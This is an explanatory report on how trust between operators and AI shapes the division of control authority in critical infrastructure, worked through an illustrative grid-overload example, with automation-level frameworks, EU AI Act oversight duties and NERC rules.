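# Trust and the Division of Control Between Human Operators and AI in Critical Infrastructure

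## What trust and control authority mean in a control room

Control room operators run power grids, railways and large process plants, and they have worked with automatic equipment for decades. AI components now recommend whole courses of action, and some can carry them out. When a problem arises, there is seldom time to debate who should act. If an AI forecasts that a transmission line will overload in twenty minutes, someone must already have decided whether the AI may act on its own, must ask first or may only advise. That decision depends on how trustworthy the AI is and how much the people working with it trust it, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both.

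### An AI that forecasts overloads

Take an invented company that runs a high-voltage transmission grid. "Operator" here means the person at the control desk, and "grid company" means the firm. Current heats a line, and a hot line sags towards the ground, so engineers give each line a rating, the load it can safely carry. At 17:00 on a windy afternoon, line 12 carries 91 per cent of its normal rating, and the AI forecasts 108 per cent by 17:20. (All figures for this control room are illustrative.) The AI has four functions:

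- **Detect.** It compares forecast flows with the ratings and flags line 12.
- **Diagnose.** It traces the coming overload to rising wind generation in the north while a parallel line is out for maintenance.
- **Choose a remedy.** It ranks the ways of moving power off the line.
- **Carry it out.** It sends commands to the switches in a substation and checks that the flow has fallen.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes the remedies available to European grid companies. A company can change the topology, meaning which lines connect to which, by switching, which costs nothing. It can also use redispatch (instructing power stations to change their output) or countertrading (buying and selling power to offset the flow), but both are expensive. Yet operators at both grid companies in the study still pick the switching remedies by hand, from experience.

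Research systems already cover all four functions. An assistant described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) recommended switching actions in under a second and left the final decision to the operator. Grid-Agent, a system covered in the survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), goes further. It tries a remedy in an isolated environment, has a second agent validate it, and can undo it before accepting it. Tools in real use have had a narrower scope. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions, which the Dutch grid company TenneT introduced to suggest switching strategies, covered eight substations and worked only a day ahead.

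### Critical infrastructure and control authority

A transmission grid is critical infrastructure because its failure endangers life or the economy. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines the term more broadly, as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Because the definition includes parts of systems, control-room software could plausibly qualify wherever the service cannot run without it.

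Control authority is the right and practical ability to decide on an action and have it carried out. An operator who may veto a switching command, but has only eight seconds to do so and no display of its effects, has the right but not the practical ability. If an AI has a live connection to the switches but no permission to use it, a software setting may be all that prevents it from acting. Authority can also be assigned separately for each function. The grid company can let the AI detect overloads on its own but forbid it to operate switches. Someone must also have the authority to change this arrangement, for instance to turn off automatic switching during a storm.

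McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, takes two views of how authority relates to trust from research on organisations. In the first, trust and control are substitutes, so low trust calls for tight formal control, and the controls can loosen as trust grows. In the second, trust and control reinforce each other. McFarland writes about weapons, but both views fit the control room. A grid company may substitute trust for control by dropping the approval step after a good year. It may also confine the AI to switches in three substations, a control that makes the AI easier for the operator to trust because a mistake can do less harm.

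### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Most of this field takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In the example, the operator's goal is to keep line 12 within its rating without cutting anyone off. The situation is uncertain because nobody at the desk can recompute every power flow in twenty minutes. The operator is vulnerable because a wrong switching action could overload other lines, and the operator would be held responsible.

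Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Suppose the operator has watched the AI's last thirty switching proposals work. That experience supports a belief about the AI. The attitude is the operator's readiness to regard line 12 as safe under the AI's control, the intention is a plan to accept the next proposal, and the behaviour is pressing "accept".

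In Lee and See's model, workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation combine with trust to form the intention to rely on it. Lack of time or a configuration error can then keep the operator from acting on that intention. An operator may trust the AI fully and still switch by hand because setting up the automatic mode takes four minutes. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, an operator with five alarms on the screen may need the AI even if they don't trust it much.

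Operators' trust in automation seems to be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both and reports that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes an experiment in which 17 military aviators did a simulated multitasking job with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The type of task and the workload predicted how the aviators used the automation, but neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their stated trust in this automation did. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest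 link, but the result agrees with the review. Comparisons between people also do not show whether an individual operator relies more on the AI as that operator's own trust grows. Designers therefore cannot use a log of accepted proposals to measure trust, or a trust questionnaire to predict what operators will do.

Lee and See also grouped the information that trust rests on into three bases: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation has done so far, such as the thirty proposals that worked. Process is how it works, for example whether it checks that the grid could survive the loss of another line. Purpose is what its designers meant it to do. An operator concerned about safety in a storm may reasonably doubt a tool designed to cut redispatch costs. New operators often learn the purpose from training material before they have seen any performance, so their trust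 can begin as something close to faith.

The model is a loop, because reliance gives the operator new information about the automation. An operator who never uses the automatic switching learns little about it, so trust has no chance to grow. The four functions differ in how much the operator can learn without relying on the AI. The operator can compare its warnings with the line readings without relying on the warnings, but can watch it carry out a remedy only by letting it do so. Trust does not fully recover when a faulty controller improves, and Lee and See suggest that one reason is that operators who have switched to manual control no longer see how well the controller works.

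### Operator trust and the trustworthiness estimate

The grid company also needs a trustworthiness estimate, a figure for how likely the AI is to perform a given function correctly under given conditions. The estimate is based on tests, simulations and operating records, and is not anyone's attitude toward the AI. It can be wrong, because nobody observes the AI's capability directly.

Writers often use "trust" for both an operator's attitude and an estimate of the system's reliability. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes trust in AI decisions as "rational trust" based on empirical evidence of performance and reliability, which sounds like an estimate. It then warns that excessive trust leads people to give up supervision, where trust can only mean an attitude. Raees and Papangelis report a similar usage, in which "actual trust" means the trustworthiness of the system. The confusion matters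 in practice. A company has measured the wrong thing if it gives the AI authority to switch because operators rate it six out of seven, or if it expects operators to use the AI because it passed its tests.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada shows how much the two can differ, although the component was an ordinary alarm system and involved no AI. Nobody can watch every reading on a grid, so alarms tell operators when a switch changes position or a line passes its limit. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, the alarm software stalled without warning the operators. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from North America's grid reliability organisation, records that no new alarm arrived after 14:14 and that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* gives the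 sequence of events. Both servers that hosted the alarm software had failed by 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the first server by 15:08. The alarms were still not working, but the staff saw healthy diagnostics and did not ask the control room about the alarms. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, though each was carrying less than its rated load. When a neighbouring utility reported trouble on one of them, an operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant.

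The alarm system's capability had dropped to zero, but the operators still treated its silence as a sign of safety. Nobody measured their attitude that afternoon, so their trust is inferred from what they did. The computer staff had received pages that should have lowered any estimate of the alarm system's capability, but that information never reached the operators.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

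Lee and See use three terms for how well trust matches capability. Calibration is the match between the operator's trust and what the AI can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the AI's capability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. To compare trust and capability on one scale, suppose the grid company asks an operator how many cases in 100 the AI will get right. The answer is strictly a belief, which comes one step before trust, but it is adequate for this comparison.

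| Function | Trustworthiness estimate (correct in 100 cases) | Operator's expectation (correct in 100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 98 | 95 |
| Diagnose | 90 | 93 |
| Choose a remedy | 85 | 95 |
| Carry it out | 99 | 80 |

*Illustrative figures.*

This operator over-trusts the AI's choice of remedy and under-trusts its switching. Averaged over the four functions, the estimate is 93 and the expectation about 91, so a single question about "the system" would have hidden both errors and made the operator look almost perfectly calibrated.

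Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the AI chooses a good remedy in 95 cases out of 100 when the grid is in its normal layout, but in only 60 when several lines are out for maintenance. The operator expects 97 and 90 respectively. Trust falls by only 7 points when capability falls by 35, so resolution is poor, and the operator over-trusts the AI most when lines are out and the grid is weakest.

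Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator's trust distinguishes between the AI's functions. If it is high, an operator who has seen two bad remedies doubts the AI's remedies but still heeds its overload warnings. If it is low, the operator starts to ignore the warnings too. People can make this distinction. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The distinction is probably harder to make when an AI presents all four functions on one screen.

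Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. If a data feed from three substations freezes at 16:00 and returns at 16:30, the AI's diagnoses deserve less trust during that half hour. An operator with low temporal specificity keeps relying on the AI as before, or hears about the fault later and avoids the AI for a month. FirstEnergy's operators carried on as before. Lee and See compare slow adjustment of trust to a time delay in a feedback loop, which makes reliance unstable.

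Maximum trust is not the aim. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) even treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. That warning is sensible, but it cannot serve as a rule for a control room, because the study's participants judged facial recognition and biometric payments from short videos, and because the right level of trust depends on what the component can do.

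### Misuse and disuse

Over-trust and under-trust are attitudes, while misuse and disuse are the corresponding failures of behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), define misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. An operator who approves a switching plan without looking at it, on a day when the AI is working from frozen data, is misusing the AI. Muting the AI's warnings after a week of false ones, and then missing a real overload, is disuse. Over-trust makes misuse more likely, but time pressure alone can lead an operator who doubts the AI to misuse it.

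Whether an act counts as misuse depends on the standard. Raees and Papangelis judge each case separately, so accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. By that standard, an operator who accepts a wrong proposal has over-relied, even if the AI is right 98 times in 100. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong, because checking everything also has drawbacks. Their view is fairer for judging an operator after an incident. The case-by-case count is still useful to a designer because it shows whether operators can tell good proposals from bad ones, which they must be able to do for an approval step to protect the grid.

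### The order of the designer's decisions

The designer starts by dividing the work into functions, listing the levels of authority the AI could hold in each, and removing those that the law or the grid's rules forbid. The designer then estimates how trustworthy the AI is in each function and measures how much the operators trust it. The designer uses both to compare the expected loss from letting the AI act with that from leaving the action to the operator, and assigns authority accordingly. These assignments should come before decisions about when authority should change during operation, how handovers will work, and what will guard against misuse and disuse.

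## Dividing the work and setting levels of authority

Designers first decide which functions go to people and which to machines, a step engineers call function allocation. Under the oldest methods, designers make this decision once and do not change it during operation.

### The Fitts list and other fixed divisions

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council. It contained 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the time. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Later writers called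 such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes three traditional strategies for dividing work. Comparison allocation follows the Fitts list and gives each function to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. On a power grid, the AI would detect overloads because it can check every line each minute, and the operator would choose the remedy because that takes judgement. Leftover allocation gives the machine every function that engineers can automate. The operator would do only what remains, perhaps phoning neighbouring grid companies and handling cases the AI cannot. Economic allocation automates a function only if that costs less than paying a person. If automatic switching needed an expensive new link to the substations, the operator would continue to switch by hand.

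Leftover and economic allocation take no account of what the remaining work is like. Inagaki warns that operators may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a function. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues argue that the functions given to people must add up to a role they find meaningful. A role that consists of phoning the neighbours and waiting for rare failures is unlikely to meet that requirement.

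Comparison allocation at least considers people, but the Fitts list is very general and has no numbers. Inagaki cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who pointed out that using the list requires context-specific data, most of which do not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts and his colleagues had seen the need for a research programme to produce such data. Advantages also change over time. An operator who chooses better remedies than the AI in the morning may choose worse ones at the end of a night shift.

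Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject such lists altogether. They object to the idea of substitution, that a machine can take over a function while the rest of the work stays the same. In their view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If the AI picks every remedy for a year, operators stop searching for remedies and start reviewing them, and they may lose the knowledge that a good review requires. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds the historical complaint that the discipline tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them with.

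De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory that engineers automate the functions machines perform better than people, not as a recipe for a particular design. This theory fits the history of aviation, robotics and cars. They concede that some of the 11 statements are out of date, because machine learning has given computers a form of inductive reasoning. They also show that the 1951 report included a warning against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. Fitts himself, though, called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

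Dekker and Woods are right that no list can settle a design, but someone must still decide whether the AI's commands can reach the switches. De Winter and Dodou similarly argue that theories of human-machine cooperation give no explicit answer on whether to automate a function. A designer can draft a division of tasks and then work out what the operator's shift would look like under it. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) likewise presents allocation as a search among alternatives, where the factors to trade off include job design and trust.

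Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, offers a better basis for the draft than general comparisons. Cummings sorts tasks by the behaviour they require and by how uncertain the situation is:

- Skill-based tasks are practised corrections of an error, such as keeping an aircraft level.
- Rule-based tasks follow a procedure.
- Knowledge-based tasks require a person to form a plan from a mental model of the situation.
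- Expertise comes from using that knowledge under very different conditions.

Computers have the clearest advantage in skill-based tasks with reliable sensors and little uncertainty. The AI is therefore well suited to sending a fixed sequence of switching commands. Choosing a remedy may be rule-based in normal conditions, but it takes expertise in a storm with three lines out, because optimisation software accounts for only the variables its designers thought to include.

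### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank introduced a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table follows a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992.

| Level | What the computer does | Line 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds a remedy and switches by hand |
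| 2 | Offers all the options | The AI lists 40 possible switching actions |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The AI lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The AI recommends opening one switch |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The AI opens it after the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The AI opens it after 60 seconds unless the operator presses "stop" |
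| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The AI opens it and reports at once |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The operator has to ask what the AI did |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The AI reports only what it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The operator has no say |

*Illustrative examples.*

In a control room, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is on the phone when the proposal appears, an AI at level 5 waits and line 12 may overload, whereas an AI at level 6 carries out the plan even though nobody has read it.

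Cummings reports the common criticism that such scales concentrate on who has exclusive control and neglect collaboration, but also credits them with giving engineers a language for discussing competing designs. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a paper in which David Kaber of North Carolina State University notes that the levels also do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. If the AI opens the wrong switch at level 6, the scale does not determine whether the operator is to blame for failing to veto the action within 60 seconds, so the grid company has to write that rule separately.

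### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each class gets its own level of automation. They judge a level first by its effect on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by the reliability of the automation and the risks of its actions.

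The four functions of the control-room AI follow this model loosely. For example, forecasting counts as analysis, although the AI needs its forecast to detect an overload. Inagaki also treats diagnosis as a kind of decision. These borderline cases do little harm as long as each function has its own level of authority.

A single number for the whole system can obscure the difference between a harmless tool and a dangerous one. An AI that detects and diagnoses problems at level 7 but leaves the choice of remedy and the switching to the operator, at level 1, averages level 4. An AI that leaves detection and diagnosis to the operator, at level 1, but chooses and carries out remedies at level 7 has the same average, although only this second system can move power around the grid without asking the operator.

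How much authority a level gives the AI also depends on the levels set for other tasks. Carrying out a remedy at level 7 gives the AI modest power if the operator chose the remedy, because the AI is then executing a human decision. If the AI also chooses the remedy at level 7, the switching happens without a prior human decision.

Aviation has examples that support giving machines low authority over actions and others that support giving them high authority. Inagaki describes the collision avoidance system on airliners, which detects a conflict and selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, but cannot fly it. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong, which it occasionally is. In the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, the pilots responded immediately to a ground warning but left the speed brake extended. Inagaki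 argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. This example supports giving a machine high authority over a narrow action that removes a contradiction in the human's own commands. In the control room, the AI might block a switching step that would cancel a remedy the operator had just approved.

Even an AI that only detects problems can have authority over operators' decisions, because it may choose which warnings they see. Some aircraft delay the fire bell during take-off until they reach about 400 feet, so that it does not distract the pilots. An AI that suppresses minor overload warnings would similarly spare grid operators distraction. But silence could then mean either that no line is at risk or that the AI has rated the risk as minor. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators misread the silence of a failed alarm system as a sign that nothing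 was wrong.

The four-function model is more useful for specifying what an AI may do than for predicting how operators will respond. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that models of types and levels of automation may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and write of "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. A grid company should therefore test its chosen levels of authority with its own operators in a simulator.

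### Sharing and trading control

A level describes who may act, but it leaves open whether the human and the machine work at the same time. In sharing, they work on one function together, and Inagaki distinguishes three types:

- **Extension** adds to what one side can do. Power steering does this for a driver, and the AI does it by testing thousands of switching combinations.
- **Relief** reduces the operator's burden. The AI might write out a switching sequence that the operator could have written.
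- **Partitioning** splits a function into complementary parts. The AI might look for switching remedies while the operator looks for power stations to redispatch.

Dividing work between human operators and an AI requires a check on the combined effect of their actions. For example, a switching action and a redispatch order may each reduce the load on one power line but together overload another.

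In trading, a function passes between the human and the automation. Pilots usually handle both horizontal and vertical navigation at take-off, may give vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A fixed allocation would not allow these changes. Trading requires rules for when control passes, who receives it and who decides. These rules become central once the AI's level of authority can change during operation.

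de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate the two arrangements as answers to the pitfalls of automation in cars. A driver and a car can both turn the same steering wheel, but two parties sending commands to one substation could easily undo each other's work. In the control room, it makes sense to share the choice of remedy and to trade the switching.

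### How recent frameworks divide authority

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) defines three configurations for power grids, railways and air traffic. Under AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but the operator carries out every action. In joint human-AI decision-making, both can observe, decide and act independently, so each needs to know what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of simple autonomous functions and ideally never has to intervene inside them. A person is still in charge of the overall task, and the system must be able to fall back to lower levels after a fault.

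Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to TenneT's GridOptions tool and find only AI-assisted full human control. They would explore the other configurations only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines four oversight modes by the role people play in each. The last column shows roughly where each mode falls on the ten levels.

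| Oversight mode | What people do | Suggested use | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping cascading failures | 7–10 |
| Human-on-the-loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | 6–7 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each action beforehand | Restoring service, reconfiguring the system | 5 |
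| Human-in-command | Set goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery | None, since people set the limits for every level |

They then match the modes to sectors, with robots and autonomous vehicles in mind. Hospital systems need human approval by default. Space robots can run automatically or under supervision in routine work, because people often cannot reach them. Energy systems need human supervision or approval, and humans take command during large outages. But the energy entry covers drones and robots that inspect pylons, pipelines and wind farms, so it does not determine the mode for switching software. Under the general criteria, a remedy for line 12 is a reconfiguration, so it needs approval.

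Both frameworks are reasoned proposals, and neither comes with an experiment comparing its modes.

### Complexity, consequence, time and reversibility

Sharma and Pursiainen choose a mode based on task complexity, risk, the consequences of error and the required response time. They also consider regulation, ethics, cognitive load and the strengths of humans and AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues give less specific criteria: the operational context, the demands of the situation and the capabilities of people and machines. They argue that no single division suits every case.

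Complex decisions can suit either the AI or the operator. The AI can quickly search a long list of possible remedies, while the operator is better suited to situations that nobody has met before. Serious consequences seem to call for human approval, but Sharma and Pursiainen automate the prevention of cascading failures, whose consequences are extremely severe. An exception makes sense here because no operator can act within milliseconds. Even then, they require safety constraints and a fallback.

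Line 12 leaves more time, and Mussi and colleagues supply a way to calculate it. Their "last time to decide" is the deadline minus the action's lead time. If switching takes three minutes to have an effect, the last time to decide before a 17:20 overload is 17:17. If redispatch takes twelve minutes, it is 17:08. An approval step works only if

time of the proposal + time for review ≤ last time to decide.

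Suppose the operator needs five minutes for a review. A proposal at 17:00 leaves enough time for either remedy. A proposal at 17:14 is too late for redispatch, and a full review would end at 17:19, two minutes too late for switching. A 60-second veto would still fit. (These times are illustrative.)

Reversibility should be a separate criterion. Neither set of criteria includes it, although Sharma and Pursiainen mention limited recoverability as a weakness of space robots. An operator can close a switch that the AI wrongly opened, but some equipment needs a cooldown before it can switch again. If a second line overloads and disconnects in the meantime, closing the switch will not reconnect that line. An action should count as reversible only if the operator can notice the mistake and undo it before the harm spreads.

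### Levels for the overload example

The table applies these criteria to line 12. "Start" marks the grid company's opening choice, "possible" marks a level it might use after gathering evidence, and "excluded" marks one it rules out. Level 1 stays available as a fallback for every function. Levels 8 to 10 are excluded for every function because the operator might never learn what the AI had done, and legal limits may rule out other levels. Under the opening choices, the operator still compares causes and remedies for every overload, which should help preserve the skills that Dekker and Woods expect automation to change.

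| Function | Advise (2–4) | Act on approval (5) | Act unless vetoed (6) | Act, then inform (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Possible: if forecasts become unreliable, the operator can judge which lines are at risk | Excluded: asking permission to give a warning only delays it | Excluded: a veto period also delays the warning | Start: a false warning moves no switches, and a late one costs the operator time |
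| Diagnose | Start at 3: the operator can check a few likely causes against the maintenance plan | Possible: the AI searches for remedies once the operator confirms a cause | Possible: when time is short, the search can begin with the likeliest cause unless the operator objects | Excluded: every remedy could rest on a cause that nobody had checked |
| Choose a remedy | Start at 3: the operator may know things the AI does not, such as where a repair crew is working | Possible: a busy operator can review one proposal faster than three | Possible: only for remedies the company approved in advance, when a full review would take too long | Excluded: a bad choice could overload other lines before the operator knew of it |
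| Carry it out | Possible: the operator can follow the AI's instructions by hand if the command link fails | Start: the operator checks the sequence, and the AI then sends it quickly and confirms that the flow has fallen | Possible: only for switching that the operator can undo before harm spreads | Possible: only when the operator chose the remedy, so that a human decision precedes the action |

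*Illustrative assignments.*

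## What the rules require and what operators now allow

Law and industry practice further narrow the choice of automation level. European law sets no maximum for grid software, but it will attach duties to AI used as a safety component. US rules mostly govern who may operate equipment and how companies must review automatic schemes, whether or not those schemes use AI. Transmission control rooms use AI for advice, while a few process plants and data centres let it adjust equipment by itself.

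### When the EU AI Act covers a control-room tool

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and electricity, gas, heating and water supplies.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says an infrastructure tool is high-risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be intended for use as a safety component, that use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the company using it must be a "critical entity", which a government designates under the 2022 directive on resilience.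 The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small utility.

The first condition will be the hardest to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that its supplier intends to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or one whose failure or malfunction would endanger either. A tool meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function. A supplier might therefore present the line 12 AI as a way to cut redispatch costs, but that would address only the first part of the definition. The second part still seems to apply if a wrong switching command could cut off a hospital.

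The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page, uses worked examples to show how officials would draw the distinction. The table compares these examples with the four functions of the control-room AI. Its last column is an inference from the examples.

| Function | Closest examples | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A tool that warns the grid control centre of a coming outage: not high-risk | Not high-risk |
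| Diagnose | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution or grid stability: high-risk. Anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks: not high-risk | Unclear |
| Choose a remedy | The same two examples | Unclear |
| Carry it out | Software that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights: high-risk | High-risk |

The two anomaly examples are hard to reconcile because both tools inform a person who then decides. A grid company whose AI diagnoses overloads could cite either example. A tool is more likely to be high-risk if it can control equipment, but it doesn't have to. The Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a water network as a safety component, although the sensor only takes measurements. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, reads the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement does not change the classification. On that reading, a grid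 company cannot take switching software out of the high-risk category by adding an "accept" button for a human operator.

The Commission leaves outage-warning tools out on the grounds that such a tool is one precaution among several, the grid can run safely without it, it does not act by itself, and a false warning causes no outage. The last reason does not cover missing warnings, such as those at FirstEnergy in 2003. If operators stop checking line loads because the AI does it for them, the tool is no longer just one precaution among several, whatever its supplier intended.

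All these examples could still change. The Commission published the draft seven weeks before the EU adopted the new definition of a safety component.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. So at the end of 2026, no grid company yet has to meet the Act's human oversight requirements.

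Companies that supply or use AI must already take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, taking account of people's training and the setting in which they will use the system. The amended text adds that companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Under this rule, a grid company would find it hard to defend giving its operators a new switching assistant without training, even before 2027.

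If a high-risk system enters service before 2 December 2027, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply, and a state-owned grid company should check whether it counts as one. The exemption matters for any plan to raise the AI's authority in stages. If a company installs the AI as an adviser in early 2027 and connects it to the switches in 2029, the new command link would look like a significant design change, so the full duties would probably begin when the AI gains the power to act.

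Companies also lack the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management.

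Annex III of the AI Act mentions road traffic but not rail. Most of the Act also does not apply directly to products covered by certain EU laws, including the law on rail equipment. The EU intends to add matching requirements to those laws instead.

### What Article 14 demands of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Suppliers can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the user company to put in place, or do both. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

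- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

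These rules do not require a person to approve every action. An AI that acts unless the operator vetoes it (level 6), or acts and then reports (level 7), could comply if the operator can follow what it does and stop it in time. Levels 8 to 10, which the grid company has already excluded, are much harder to reconcile with the duty to monitor.

Pressing the stop button partway through a remedy may be unsafe. Suppose a remedy for line 12 consists of five switching steps, and the operator presses "stop" after the third. The half-finished layout may load the remaining lines more heavily than either the old layout or the new one. Reaching a safe state would then mean finishing the sequence or returning to the start, and the designer has to work out in advance which is safe at each step.

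The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. So a high-risk system that only gives advice is still subject to the oversight duty, even though a person makes the final choice. But the duty is only to enable people to stay aware of the bias. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong proposals operators may accept, and it does not expressly require testing whether operators notice wrong proposals. A company could formally comply with a training slide and an on-screen warning. A simulator exercise with deliberately wrong proposals would be far better evidence that its approval step works.

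Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs a manager's permission to switch the AI off does not have the necessary authority. The company must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

### How US rules treat automatic action

NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, writes mandatory standards for functions and equipment, which apply to AI indirectly. Its standard PER-003 requires grid companies to staff real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate. Its glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Under these rules, an AI's proposal has no formal authority until a certified operator acts on it.

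Grid companies have nevertheless used automatic switching for decades. One type of system, which NERC calls a remedial action scheme, detects predetermined conditions on the grid and responds automatically, for example by disconnecting a power station or reconfiguring lines. Standard PRC-012 requires a company to submit the design of a new or functionally modified scheme to its reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, before putting the scheme into service. Reviewers consider, among other things, what happens if the scheme operates when it should not.

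An AI that opened switches to relieve line 12 would do much the same job, but it fits the definition badly. An AI that searches thousands of switching combinations lacks the short list of triggers and responses that an engineer can check one by one in a conventional scheme, and retraining it might count as a functional modification that needs another review. The grid company could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the AI to a few remedies that the coordinator has already examined and letting it decide only when to use them.

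NERC's cybersecurity standards cover computer equipment whose loss, failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. AI with a live link to substation switches would very probably fall under these standards, while a tool that only prepares plans for the next day might not. Connecting an advisory tool to the switches would therefore bring new security duties as well as new operational risks.

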